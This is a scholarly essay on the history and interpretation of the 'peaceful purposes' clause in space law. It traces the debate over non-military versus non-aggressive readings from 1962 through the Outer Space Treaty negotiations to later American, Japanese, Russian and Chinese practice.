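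His claim is more convincing if a "workable" line is one that other governments could check. From the ground, they would have had great difficulty telling a camera pointed at clouds from one pointed at airfields. An inspector who examined the camera before launch would probably have known, but the interagency committee wanted to refuse such inspections. To that extent, the line was unworkable because the United States had decided against the inspections that would have made it work.

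Gore's alternative test is simple to apply to a camera but much harder to apply to a weapon, because the weapon's lawfulness depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The word "beneficial" might have added a requirement that an activity do some good as well as no harm, but Gore did not say who had to benefit or who would decide. When an American delegate repeated the definition in 1965, the delegate left out "beneficial" and defined "peaceful" as "non-aggressive rather than non-military".

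### How far the Antarctic argument reaches

Csatorday's argument is an early version of the objection that reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" makes a peaceful-purposes clause redundant. The argument is sound but limited, since lawyers generally avoid readings that make a clause redundant.

Gore could have made two replies. One is that treaties and resolutions often repeat existing duties for emphasis, as resolution 1721 did when it affirmed that the Charter applies in space. The better reply is that Article I of the Antarctic Treaty expressly bans military measures, and a lawyer could argue that its drafters would hardly have needed to do this if "peaceful" already ruled them out. On this view the Antarctic comparison favours Gore, because it shows that governments write an explicit ban when they want to exclude armed forces, and nobody had written one for space.

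I would not give that reply too much weight, because careful drafters also spell out a meaning that everyone shares, to forestall later argument.

Csatorday conceded that the Charter did not stop military uses of space, which was why he asked for a new convention. This implies that in 1962 no binding rule reserved orbit for non-military purposes. Even on Hungary's account, the United States had by then departed from its own proposals and from the usual meaning of "peaceful", but had not violated a treaty.

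Both sides compared space to the high seas, but the analogy helped the Americans more. Csatorday mentioned the freedom of the seas as a model for space law, and the interagency committee cited it to argue that states may observe one another from places that nobody owns. Romania's delegate said that spying from orbit broke "all international rules" but did not name one.

### Why Moscow gave way

The revised draft that the Soviet Union presented in April 1963 still included the principle against intelligence satellites, as The Press reported in *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* (1963). On 13 December that year, the General Assembly unanimously adopted the Declaration of Legal Principles, a non-binding statement on the exploration and use of space, without that principle.

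The usual explanation for why the Soviet Union stopped demanding a ban on spy satellites is that it had acquired its own. It had been flying Zenit photographic satellites since 1962, and a declaration against the practice would have embarrassed both superpowers. This is surely part of the answer, but Soviet diplomats kept demanding the ban for about a year after Zenit began to work. They may have thought the ban still favoured them, since the United States was an open country and Moscow had other ways to learn about its forces.

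Relations between the superpowers also improved that summer. In a State Department memorandum, *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, Cleveland and Meeker (1963) advised approaching Moscow again because the nuclear test ban talks and the Soviet split with China had made agreement more likely. They cautioned that Soviet policy on space law might not have changed. Parts of the final Declaration came from the department's proposals.

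Bargaining probably mattered as well. The United States would not accept a ban on spy satellites, and there would be no declaration without its consent. By dropping the ban, the Soviet Union obtained a text that contained most of its other principles. It also had its own spy satellites by then, so it had less reason to hold up the rest of the text over the ban. Kolosov, a Russian professor of international law, lists the ban among three Soviet proposals that the Declaration omitted, but does not say why his government let it go.

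### What the Declaration left out

The Declaration confirms that all states are free to explore and use space, that no state may appropriate it, and that international law, including the UN Charter, applies there. It also makes states liable for damage their space objects cause. "Peaceful purposes" appears only in the preamble, which recognises humanity's common interest in peaceful exploration and use. None of the principles reserves space for peaceful purposes, and the Declaration neither defines "peaceful" nor mentions reconnaissance.

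Persoz finds that Brazil, India, Italy, Japan and Lebanon complained that the Declaration did not outlaw non-peaceful uses. When India's delegate pressed both superpowers on the point, each replied that it favoured exclusively peaceful use but linked the matter to disarmament. The smaller states voted for the text anyway, partly because they wanted some rules in place before the two space powers settled everything through their own conduct.

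Their votes are weak evidence that they accepted Gore's definition, because it was not in the text and the Soviet bloc had contested the American position within a day of hearing it. The unanimous vote does show that by the end of 1963 no government was prepared to block an agreement on space law over spy satellites. Many governments apparently tolerated the satellites while still thinking of them as military. By 1964 ten delegations had called for a binding rule reserving all of space for peaceful purposes. One of them, the United Arab Republic, cited a conference of non-aligned states that wanted a treaty "prohibiting the utilization of outer space for military purposes".

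## 1966–1967: What the Outer Space Treaty reserved for peaceful purposes

Some governments wanted a binding rule for all of space, but the negotiations in 1966 began with the Moon. In February the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing there. Nobody knew what materials the Moon might hold or which country would land people on it first, and Persoz argues that this uncertainty pushed the United States to accept a binding treaty. On 7 May President Lyndon Johnson proposed one for the Moon and other celestial bodies. It would forbid testing weapons, conducting military manoeuvres and stationing weapons of mass destruction there. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, answered at the end of the month with four similar principles, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June.

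The UN's 28-member legal subcommittee on space debated the drafts in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August and in New York for five days in September. Governments settled the last disputes in private talks that autumn, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty unanimously on 19 December.

### How Article IV took shape

*The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), written by two NASA lawyers, identifies scope as the most obvious difference between the drafts. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. India, Japan, Austria, France and Mexico joined the Soviet bloc in preferring the wider scope, and delegates argued that several articles would be very hard to apply to celestial bodies alone. The United States accepted the wider scope early in the Geneva session.

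The peaceful-purposes clause stayed narrow, though. Both drafts applied it only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. For orbit, the Soviet draft proposed a ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The General Assembly had already urged all states to observe such a ban in a 1963 resolution. The Americans accepted the Soviet wording of the ban, and it became the first paragraph of Article IV.

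American delegates said they wanted the second paragraph to follow the Antarctic Treaty, especially its ban on non-peaceful uses. Their permission for military personnel closely resembles the Antarctic one. But the combined article they tabled on 1 August prohibited only bases, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres, with no equivalent of the Antarctic ban on "any measures of a military nature". The Soviet Union asked for two changes to this article, and neither would have restored the general ban.

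### The failed proposals to include orbit

Argentina proposed that Article I reserve all of outer space exclusively for peaceful purposes, but the Soviet Union dismissed the idea. India made a similar proposal and reminded both superpowers of their earlier statements supporting the idea, but its proposal also failed.

On 4 August, the last day in Geneva, six delegations recorded their disappointment, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966). Austria, Japan and Mexico still hoped to extend the clause to all of space, and Iran supplied wording that would have done so. Brazil's delegate said the omission went against the UN's entire approach to the problem.

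India's delegate, Krishna Rao, objected that the draft treaty used the phrase "outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies" almost everywhere, but the peaceful-purposes clause omitted the words "outer space". He said a reader could infer that the treaty gave "legal licence" for non-peaceful uses of the rest of space, which he thought would contradict customary law and make the whole treaty meaningless. He also suggested, perhaps drily, that the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space consider changing its name to match the treaty's title.

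The superpowers had an obvious reason to refuse. Dembling and Arons write that both were known to have launched military satellites, and that discussing a ban on them would have raised controversial issues that belonged in disarmament talks. They call the final text the most practical way to get a treaty quickly. The Soviet delegation had demanded a ban on spy satellites three years earlier, but now said that the use of outer space "for exclusively peaceful purposes" was one of the questions to deal with after the treaty.

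Neither superpower had anything military on the Moon to give up. Article IV reserves for peaceful purposes roughly the places where the two governments had no military equipment in 1966 and leaves out those where they had a great deal.

### The loophole for military equipment

The longest argument over Article IV was about equipment. The American text allowed "any types of personnel or equipment" for scientific research or another peaceful purpose. The Soviet Union accepted military personnel but wanted to ban military equipment from celestial bodies. Its chief delegate, Platon Morozov, said that states could use scientific research as a pretext, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966).

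The Soviet delegation called the American permission a loophole, and Hungary and Mongolia agreed. Mongolia's delegate did not object to soldiers, since many countries used them for civilian work in peacetime. Hungary accepted them only if they served no military purpose. Bulgaria thought a ban on military equipment might avert "future disaster".

Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation, replied that much of the equipment used in space, including the rockets that carried astronauts, came from military research. Britain's delegate added that a military origin should not rule out a clearly peaceful use. Morozov conceded that the rockets were an obvious case and said that equipment used exclusively for military purposes should not go to the Moon.

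By then both sides were talking about use, so their positions were closer than they sounded, but they still differed over dual-use items. Suppose a lunar expedition guided its vehicles with a radar that an army had developed. The Soviet ban would have excluded the radar as military equipment. The American text would have allowed it, but a visitor who saw the radar at work might not learn whether an army was also receiving the data.

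The Soviet Union also wanted to add "installations" to the list of banned military structures. Morozov's delegation gave little reason for this, except perhaps that the Russian words for "bases" and "fortifications" did not cover everything a state might build. Goldberg thought "installations" far too vague. The Americans may have worried that the word would cover a research station that soldiers had built or lived in. The text that the United Nations (1966) circulated after the Geneva session had square brackets around both "installations" and "and equipment" to show that the delegations had not agreed on them.

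They settled both points together after the New York session. The United States accepted "installations", and the Soviet Union dropped its ban on military equipment. The agreed sentence permits "any equipment or facility necessary for peaceful exploration" of celestial bodies. This is narrower than the American proposal because the equipment must be necessary and must serve exploration. Military personnel, by contrast, may also work for "any other peaceful purposes".

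Dembling and Arons concluded that a state could not place military equipment on a celestial body unless it could show that the equipment served only peaceful exploration or use. That is a surprisingly strict rule for American government lawyers to propose, even in a personal capacity. But Article IV does not specify who must prove what, and the treaty creates no institution to judge the proof.

### Objections to "non-aggressive"

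The arrangement depended on the word "peaceful", which the treaty still does not define. In July Hungary's delegate asked for a definition because "some authorities in the United States" took the word to mean non-aggressive rather than non-military, a reading Hungary considered improper. On 4 August Hungary called the American position on peaceful use inconsistent.

India raised the matter again in December, when the General Assembly's First Committee considered the finished text. Its delegate regretted that, in connection with the permission for military personnel and equipment, someone had "emphatically asserted" that "peaceful" meant "merely 'non-aggressive'". Persoz finds no American statement of that definition in the 1966 records, so the assertion may have come in a meeting that left no published record. But the United States had stated the definition publicly in 1962, through Senator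 Gore, and again in 1965.

Two delegations complained about the American reading during the negotiations. Their objections suggest that the reading predated the treaty and, equally, that the other parties did not accept it simply by signing.

Other governments described the clause as barring military use. The Soviet delegate told the General Assembly that the treaty prohibited the use of the Moon for military purposes, and Belgium described it in much the same way. France spoke of a "prohibition of militarization", and the United Arab Republic of "non-militarization". The United Nations recorded in August that even Australia, a close American ally, welcomed the agreement to "demilitarize the moon and celestial bodies".

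These statements are some evidence, but several may describe the effect of the whole paragraph, including its bans on bases, installations and weapons tests, rather than the meaning of "peaceful" alone. A delegate who took "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive could still have said, a little loosely, that the treaty demilitarised the Moon.

### Visits "on a basis of reciprocity"

The American draft adapted the Antarctic inspection clause. Every station, installation, vehicle and piece of equipment on a celestial body would be open "at all times" to other states active there. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of open access but wanted visits to be reciprocal and scheduled by mutual agreement.

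Soviet delegates said that an absolute right of entry could endanger astronauts or disrupt their work. Goldberg objected that requiring prior agreement "implied a sort of veto". Mexico's delegate added that nobody could tell whether negotiating such agreements would take hours or months.

Requiring advance notice of visits was a fairly simple solution to the safety problem, and Japan and Italy both suggested versions of it. In New York the United States gave up "at all times" and proposed a sentence requiring visitors to give reasonable advance notice, so that the two sides could consult, take precautions and avoid disrupting the station. Goldberg later told American senators that the notice requirement gave the host no veto. He also said that Antarctic rules did not suit the Moon, because a visitor there might interfere with an oxygen supply. He thought forbidden activities on the Moon would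 be "immensely difficult" to hide for the foreseeable future.

"Reciprocity" caused more trouble because the Soviet delegation never adequately defined it. Delegates thought of several possible meanings, which Dembling and Arons record:

- A state that had no wish to inspect others could keep everyone out of its own stations.
- A state with no station on the Moon would have no right to visit anyone else's.
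- A state with one station could visit only one of a rival's five.

The second possibility worried countries with small space programmes or none, since it would turn inspection into a privilege of the two superpowers.

Goldberg offered to accept the word "reciprocity" if everyone understood it in a limited sense. A state would have to admit visitors whether or not it had asked to visit anyone, but it could turn away visitors from a state that had refused to admit its own. This reading keeps the right of access almost intact and adds a penalty for obstruction. Article XII includes the Soviet word but not Goldberg's interpretation, which appears in his speeches and in what Dembling and Arons call an understanding "apparently reached". A government that wanted to keep inspectors out could dispute that understanding.

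Article XII is therefore weaker than the Antarctic right of access at any time. But it is wider than the American draft in that it opens stations to representatives of all parties to the treaty, not only those of states active on celestial bodies.

### Why no one may inspect a satellite

Article XII's access clause applies only to celestial bodies because it came from a draft that covered nothing else. When the delegations extended the treaty to all of space, they left the clause as it was. India suggested adding "outer space" because it assumed states would one day build platforms there, but the other delegations seem not to have taken the suggestion seriously.

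Inspecting satellites in orbit was hardly practical in 1966, but inspecting them on the launch pad was. President Eisenhower had proposed to the General Assembly in 1960 that the United Nations verify all spacecraft launches. Neither 1966 draft revived the idea, most likely because inspectors would have seen the reconnaissance satellites that both superpowers were launching in secret. As a result, the ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit also lacks an inspection provision.

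The treaty has two weaker provisions that might have helped, but both lost force in the negotiations. One concerns tracking stations, which follow objects in flight. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted a tracking station for one party to offer the same facilities to every other party. Dembling and Arons thought the Soviet aim was to catch up with the American worldwide network. Britain complained that the proposal would not even require the launching state to tell the observers what its satellite did. The final Article X only requires a country to consider requests on an equal footing.

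The other provision concerns reports. Goldberg wanted to require states to report on their activities on celestial bodies, because only this would assure others that those activities were peaceful. The Soviet Union insisted that reports be voluntary. As a compromise, Article XI commits states to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves each government to judge what is feasible. However, the article covers activities anywhere in space, not only on celestial bodies.

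The Soviet Union also did not want an international official to oversee compliance. Morozov said his government would not give the Secretary-General any function that might look like a role in applying the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1966). The United States had proposed that the International Court of Justice settle disputes, while the Soviet draft provided only for consultation. Both wanted a treaty soon, so neither insisted on its position, and the final text has no procedure for deciding what "peaceful" means.

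### Was orbit ever reserved?

The prominent space law scholar Bin Cheng and many military lawyers hold that the treaty never reserved orbit for peaceful purposes. On this view, no one needs to redefine "peaceful" for military satellites to be lawful, because the clause containing the word does not apply to them.

The wording of Article IV and the negotiating record both strongly support this reading. Argentina and India proposed including the rest of space, the superpowers refused, and the disappointed delegations described the result as an omission. It would be odd to read into the treaty a rule that delegations had openly sought and failed to get.

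There are still three ways to argue that the treaty reserved orbit for peaceful purposes. One relies on Article I, which requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". A spy satellite arguably benefits only its owner. But when Senators Fulbright and Gore asked in 1967 whether Article I would force the United States to share its communications satellites, including military ones, Goldberg answered that the article stated general goals. His answer does not bind other parties, but Article I would be a roundabout way to ban military satellites, which the delegations had failed to ban directly.

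Brazil relied on earlier General Assembly resolutions and the 1963 Declaration. These do speak of peaceful purposes, but they were not binding.

On India's appeal to customary law, Persoz mentions the possibility that so many calls for a peaceful-purposes rule created "instant" custom, as arguably happened with the right of satellites to pass over other countries. The comparison is weak. States had launched satellites over one another's territory without protest, so their practice matched the legal opinion that this was allowed. Practice did not match the calls for a peaceful-purposes rule, since the two states most active in space were both using it for military purposes and both resisted a binding rule.

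Cheng's view is therefore convincing about orbit, but it does not settle what "peaceful" means on the Moon. Persoz lists Cheng among the writers who read the word as non-military, which is compatible with Cheng's view about orbit. Together, the two positions imply that the American definition was mistaken on the Moon and that orbit did not require it.

The definition had mattered more in 1962, when other governments were asking for a rule covering all of space and might have succeeded. The narrow scope of Article IV removed most of the need for the definition.

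### Did practice empty the phrase?

Persoz, by contrast, builds on earlier writers such as Ivan Vlasic and Marko Markoff. He argues that most states understood "peaceful" to mean non-military when they adopted the treaty, and that the space powers' later practice gradually emptied the word of meaning.

The best evidence that "peaceful" required more than compliance with the UN Charter is that the superpowers refused to extend the clause to orbit. The Charter already applied throughout space, so if the word had required only compliance with it, the extension would have pleased a dozen governments without adding any new duty. The superpowers presumably refused because they thought the word might require more. Sweden, Pakistan and Austria said in December that the Charter still restrained military activity in space even though Article IV did not fully demilitarise it, which suggests that they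 saw the Charter as the weaker rule.

Dembling and Arons unintentionally support Persoz here. They too thought military uses of orbit had to be "nonaggressive", but they based this on Article III and the UN Charter, not on the word "peaceful".

One of Goldberg's own arguments also fits the non-military reading better. He said that the American text on equipment would keep a nuclear-armed rocket off the Moon because nobody could be using such a rocket for scientific research. He was judging the equipment by what it is for, whereas under the non-aggressive reading, a rocket that merely stood there would not necessarily break the rule. He conceded nothing with this example, since another part of the treaty banned nuclear weapons on the Moon anyway, but one would not expect a firm believer in the non-aggressive reading to argue this way.

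However, the refusal to reserve orbit does not prove that Washington read "peaceful" as non-military. A government that preferred "non-aggressive" would have had the same reason to refuse, because it knew that other states disagreed and would use the clause against its satellites. Persoz makes much the same point by attributing the refusal to the risk that "peaceful" would be understood as non-military. The refusal is good evidence of how other states were likely to read the word, but weaker evidence that all the parties shared one meaning.

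Persoz concludes that the good-faith interpretation of "peaceful purposes" in 1967 was "non-military". This seems right as a description of the majority view, but it overstates what the parties agreed, because one of the two states that drafted the treaty had twice said the opposite in public. Persoz is also inconsistent in treating American silence in 1966 as consent while warning that other states' later silence proves little.

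Persoz accepts that the binding "peaceful purposes" clause covers only celestial bodies, so the argument that practice emptied the phrase of meaning does not make military satellites illegal. The satellites instead eroded a widely shared aim for space as a whole.

### Was the ambiguity deliberate?

A third explanation is that the negotiators knew they disagreed about "peaceful" and left it undefined so that everyone could sign. They certainly knew about the disagreement, since Hungary asked for a definition. The Soviet Union shared Hungary's view but did not delay the treaty to get a definition. Both superpowers were in a hurry to have rules in place before anyone landed on the Moon, and they did much of their bargaining in private.

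They handled "reciprocity" the same way. The United States accepted the word, which the Soviet Union would not define, and announced its own interpretation. Dembling and Arons acknowledge that the treaty "leaves much to interpretation by the parties", although their examples are practical matters such as inspection and tracking.

No document in the published record, however, shows the negotiators agreeing to leave "peaceful" vague, and they may simply have been too busy to settle its meaning. They may also have thought the word mattered little on the Moon once they had banned bases, installations, manoeuvres and weapons tests by name. Deliberate ambiguity is still a plausible explanation for the undefined meaning of "peaceful". It does not explain the treatment of orbit, because the text clearly left orbit out of the peaceful-purposes clause, and delegates complained about the omission.

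### A gap in scope and a dispute over meaning

The treaty's allowance of military satellites and the reading of "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" have separate causes, though accounts of how space law became permissive usually present them together. Military satellites are allowed because of a gap in the scope of the peaceful-purposes clause, which was in both drafts from June 1966 and does not depend on what any word means. The dispute over the meaning of "peaceful" was on record from 1962 and matters only where the clause applies.

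We can see the difference by varying the place and the meaning of "peaceful" separately for two examples, a spy satellite in orbit and an army's rover that photographs another state's station on the Moon.

| | "Peaceful" means non-military | "Peaceful" means non-aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **The clause covers only celestial bodies (the 1967 text)** | Satellite allowed, rover banned | Satellite allowed, rover probably allowed |
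| **The clause covers all of space (as Argentina and India wanted)** | Satellite banned, rover banned | Satellite allowed, rover probably allowed |

The treaty allows the satellite under either meaning of "peaceful purposes". The choice of meaning affects only the rover, and no army had a rover on the Moon. Hungary's definition would therefore not have banned any existing satellites, even if it had been accepted. If Argentina and India had succeeded in widening the scope, the United States could still have replied that spying is not aggression. To keep military satellites out of orbit, the treaty would have needed both the wider scope and an explicit ban on military measures, like the one in the Antarctic Treaty.

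"Drift" is therefore a poor description of what happened up to 1967, because American policy changed before there was a treaty to interpret. If the meaning of Article IV drifted after 1967, it must have done so among the governments that had read it as a ban on military use.

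## 1967–2018: How other states adopted the non-aggressive reading

The Soviet Union had told the General Assembly that the Outer Space Treaty barred military use of the Moon. It had also tried to outlaw spy satellites, but within five years of the treaty taking effect, it promised not to interfere with American ones.

### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) provided for no inspectors, so each side had to check the other's compliance from a distance. Article XII required each party to use "national technical means of verification", meaning its own satellites and other sensors. It also barred each party from interfering with the other's sensors or deliberately hiding things from them.

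Article XII mentions neither satellites nor peaceful purposes. But the United Nations' *Study on the application of confidence-building measures in outer space* (1993), written by government experts, concluded that the rule against interference implicitly protects reconnaissance satellites, and that the two superpowers had legitimized the satellites they used to monitor arms agreements. The superpowers included similar provisions in an agreement on offensive missiles signed the same day, and again in the START I treaty of 1991.

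The protection covers only monitoring compliance with the treaty, and only if a party does this "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". A Soviet lawyer could still have argued that spying from orbit broke those principles. But a camera that counts missile launchers also finds targets for bombers, so in practice neither side could protect the first use without protecting the second.

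The United Nations experts also pointed to two 1971 agreements. Under one, the superpowers moved their emergency hotline onto satellites, with each side providing one circuit. The other dealt with accidental nuclear war, and the experts thought it legitimised some military satellite systems outright.

Persoz suggests that countries without satellites came to see a complete ban on military uses as less urgent because satellites had become stabilising. Satellites gave each superpower about half an hour's warning of a nuclear attack and made it possible to check arms control agreements.

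None of this required redefining "peaceful". Christol (1985), in *The Common Interest in the Exploration, Use and Exploitation of Outer Space*, quotes an authoritative 1976 Soviet commentary that still read the Outer Space Treaty as providing for "the total demilitarization of celestial bodies" but only partial demilitarisation of space as a whole. The Soviet Union could accept spy satellites and keep the non-military reading for the Moon, because the peaceful-purposes clause did not apply in orbit.

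### The Moon Agreement and the French declaration

Governments could have settled the meaning of "peaceful" when they negotiated the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), but they did not. Article 3(1) repeats that the Moon is "exclusively for peaceful purposes", and Article 3(2) bans any threat or use of force there and "any other hostile act". Persoz found no discussion of "peaceful" in the legal subcommittee's records from those years, although delegates may have discussed it in a working group that kept no records.

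The ban on force can be used to argue for either reading of "peaceful." The word might mean more than not using force, since otherwise the first paragraph would add nothing to the second. But if it already excluded everything military, the drafters would hardly have needed the ban.

France signed in January 1980 with a declaration that Persoz treats as a turning point. In 1966 France had spoken of a "prohibition of militarization". On Persoz's account, France adopted the American reading of "peaceful" in 1980 by declaring that Article 3 only reaffirmed the UN Charter's ban on force. Persoz also infers that most states still held the non-military reading, since otherwise France would not have felt the need to make the declaration.

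The declaration supports neither conclusion, because it refers expressly to "article 3, paragraph 2", the paragraph on force, and not to the peaceful-purposes clause in paragraph 1. France may have wanted to stop "hostile act" from covering conduct that falls short of force, such as jamming. If so, it was limiting a broad restriction to what the Charter already forbids, as the United States had done with "peaceful", but it was interpreting a different term.

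Judging by the Dutch Treaty Database, no other state objected to the declaration. Persoz warns against treating this silence as consent, because governments do not automatically answer one another's declarations and those interested in the Moon Agreement were mostly arguing about who could exploit lunar resources.

A simpler reason to discount the silence is that a non-party's view of a little-used treaty gives other states little cause to react. France never ratified the agreement, so it has no Article 3 obligations that its declaration could limit. Only 17 states are parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

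### Five American definitions

Meanwhile, the United States had started to write its reading into presidential policy. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 space policy, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–37*, committed the country to using space for peaceful purposes and included a sentence on what those purposes allow. President Ronald Reagan kept the sentence in a classified directive of July 1982, and a public fact sheet issued the same day gave a shorter version (both Reagan Library, 1982). Grunert quotes the sentence George W. Bush used in 2006, and Persoz quotes Barack Obama's.

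| Policy | What "peaceful purposes" allow |
|---|---|
| Carter, 1978 (classified) | "military and intelligence-related activities in pursuit of national security and other goals" |
| Reagan, 1982 (classified) | The same |
| Reagan, 1982 (public) | "activities in pursuit of national security goals" |
| Bush, 2006 | "defense and intelligence-related activities in pursuit of national interests" |
| Obama, 2010 | use of space for "national and homeland security activities" |

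Persoz dates this kind of definition to 1988, but Carter had already adopted it in 1978. Carter's version was confidential, so other governments could not accept or reject it. The public version of 1982 is therefore the earliest of these texts that could count towards a shared understanding, and it leaves out the words "military" and "intelligence".

An American delegate, R. H. Milton, was more direct that November. He told the United Nations First Committee to concentrate on "aggressive military use of space" with any device, rather than on whether the device was military. Christol treats this as an official endorsement of the view that aggression is the opposite of peaceful use, which by then was "prevailing, but not unanimous".

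Senator Gore's 1962 definition limited "peaceful" activities to those that complied with the UN Charter. The later policies define "peaceful" by what it permits, so any limit has to come from another sentence, such as the reference to international law in Obama's policy. Taken alone, the later definitions exclude almost nothing that a government would want to do for its own security. Grunert, who thinks American military activity in orbit is lawful, similarly says they leave the term so broad that it provides "no meaningful constraint".

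The changes in wording matter less than what the policies have in common. "National interests" is broader than "national security", but there is no sign that Bush's officials thought the old phrase had prevented them from doing something. Persoz points out that all the policies apply "peaceful purposes" to space as a whole, without separating orbit from celestial bodies. The United States had no legal need to call its satellites peaceful, since the clause did not cover them. By doing so for decades, it gave the phrase a meaning that suited satellites, and other governments could then apply that meaning to the Moon.

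### The Gulf War

The usual defence of military satellites in the 1970s was that they helped keep the peace. Carter's directive already listed wider functions, including "targeting" and "battlefield surveillance", but that part was secret too. The wider use became public in 1991, when an American-led coalition relied on satellites for navigation, communications and pictures of the ground as it drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Persoz quotes a description of the war as a "quantum leap" in that reliance.

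Two years later the United Nations experts counted about 300 working satellites, more than half of them with military or national security missions. They explained that navigation satellites could guide an aircraft to a tanker for refuelling and then to its target, where it could drop ordinary bombs with almost the same accuracy as far more expensive "smart" bombs.

A satellite that guides bombers is not peaceful on the non-military reading, but on the non-aggressive reading it can be, if the use of force is lawful. The UN Security Council had authorised force against Iraq, so the coalition's satellites counted as peaceful on the second reading. If Iraq had used satellites to guide its invasion of Kuwait a few months earlier, they would not have.

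The experts, from countries including Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Russia, described all this without suggesting that it was unlawful. Yet in the foreword the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, wrote that international agreements had aimed at "preventing the militarization of outer space". In 1993 people at the United Nations could evidently still speak of militarisation as something to prevent, even though the study treated it as something that had already happened.

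### How Japan changed its rule

Japan is a better example of a word changing meaning, because its own rule covered orbit. In May 1969 the lower house of parliament resolved that Japan would develop and use space objects, and the rockets that launch them, only for peaceful purposes. The government explained that "peaceful" meant non-military. The resolution was not a statute, but later governments treated it as settled policy. The law that founded Japan's space agency in 1969 contained a similar restriction.

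Read strictly, the resolution kept Japan's armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces, from using satellites at all, whereas the Outer Space Treaty let them operate any satellite that did not carry weapons of mass destruction.

By the 1980s that had become inconvenient. The Japanese navy wanted to receive signals from an American naval communications satellite, and civilians were already using satellites for telephone calls and television. In February 1985 the government announced that the forces could use any type of satellite that had come into general use, and satellites with similar functions. It presented this as an application of the 1969 resolution, not a change to it.

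The idea is reasonable for a telephone call, which is much the same for military and civilian users. But the test depends on what the civilian market offers. As companies launch better satellites, the armed forces may use better ones too, and the meaning of "peaceful" expands without anyone deciding to expand it.

In August 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, and by the end of the year Japan's cabinet had decided to build what it called information-gathering satellites. It said they were for security and disaster response, and it put them under the Cabinet Secretariat instead of the armed forces. Their cameras would show objects about a metre across. Commercial operators were about to sell images of similar quality, so the government could maintain that the satellites passed its 1985 test. The first two, which were spy satellites in most respects, went into orbit in 2003.

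The Basic Space Law of 2008 made such arguments largely unnecessary. It requires Japan to use space in line with its treaties and the pacifism of its constitution, and makes national security one of the aims of space policy. The law therefore allows military satellites for defence, a position close to the non-aggressive reading but further limited by the constitution.

Japan's parliament changed the rule openly, but only after governments had spent more than twenty years widening it through interpretation. By 2008 Japan had been operating its own reconnaissance satellites for five years, and returning to the original meaning would have meant giving them up.

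### The Russian and Chinese drafts

By then, most governments that opposed an arms race in space had stopped asking for the removal of military satellites. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, has had the "prevention of an arms race in outer space" on its agenda since 1982. The Soviet proposal of 1958 had instead referred to military use.

India also adopted the non-aggressive reading. In 1966 its delegate protested that the treaty seemed to permit non-peaceful uses of orbit. But Lele (2017), in *Fifty Years of the Outer Space Treaty*, a volume from a New Delhi defence institute, describes efforts to keep space "peaceful (in spite of being used for military purposes)". In the foreword, the institute's director, Jayant Prasad, accepts surveillance and weapons guidance as defence uses of satellites and says such uses ensure strategic stability, though he also stresses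 India's long opposition to putting weapons in space.

Russia and China took this position in the draft treaty they submitted to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008 and revised in 2014. The draft would ban placing weapons in outer space and threatening or using force there, but it would not restrict spy satellites, and it preserves the right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

Persoz relies heavily on the informal talks that preceded the draft, where delegates from more than 50 states discussed what "peaceful" meant. In the records Persoz cites, peaceful purposes include "non-aggressive" military use and "appropriate defence activities in pursuit of national security and other goals". The last eight words match the end of Carter's 1978 definition, so somebody at the talks was probably working from an American text. In later debates at the Conference, Persoz finds only one statement,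 by Canada, that still distinguished celestial bodies from the rest of space.

This is the best evidence that other states had adopted the American reading, but they had not adopted all of it. According to the same records, delegates wanted to clarify "peaceful" as "prohibiting weapons in space but allowing military uses of space". This third meaning falls between the other two. It bans a satellite that carries a conventional missile but has never fired it, which the non-aggressive reading allows because possession is not a use of force. But it allows the spy satellite and the bomber's navigation satellite, which the non-military reading would exclude.

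The draft also suggests that Russia and China did not think the Outer Space Treaty already banned conventional weapons from orbit. If they had, they could have accused the United States of planning a breach, and would have had less need for a new treaty. The United States objected to the draft, and the Conference never adopted it.

### Is this subsequent practice?

Grunert believes that most space-faring states now agree with the American interpretation. Wiggins's McGill University thesis, *False start* (2024), likewise finds that state practice has gradually linked "peaceful purposes" with non-aggressive use. They are probably right about how governments talk, but conduct counts as subsequent practice in the full sense only if it applies the treaty and establishes that the parties agree on what it means.

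The main problem is that almost none of this conduct applied the clause, because the satellites were in orbit and the clause covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. No state is known to have carried out a military programme on the Moon between 1967 and 2018, so other parties had nothing there to accept or protest against.

The treaty's preamble uses the same phrase for all of space, and a defender of the American reading could argue that a phrase should have one meaning throughout a treaty. This argument has some force, and it makes the American policies and the Geneva talks relevant. But the preamble only expresses an aim. A government may not contest a loose reading of an aim, and still object if another state relies on that reading to put a military surveillance post on the Moon.

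Agreement among the parties is also hard to show. Lele counts 104 parties to the Outer Space Treaty in January 2017. About half that many states attended the informal talks, which were not binding, and those that spoke favoured a weapons ban that the United States did not accept. The parties seem to agree at most that unarmed military support from orbit is compatible with "peaceful", and even that agreement is inferred partly from the silence of states with no satellites of their own.

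The practice therefore does not establish an agreed interpretation of Article IV, but it can still serve as supplementary evidence. It also makes the non-aggressive reading respectable for the Moon, though most governments did not consider it so in 1967. Persoz adds that the International Law Commission does not regard even an established subsequent practice as conclusive, since an interpreter must weigh it with the treaty's wording, context and purpose.

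Persoz explains the spread of the non-aggressive reading as the result of a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they copy its permissive reading. Persoz thinks this led Russia and China to adopt the reading after American planners began to speak of denying enemies the use of space.

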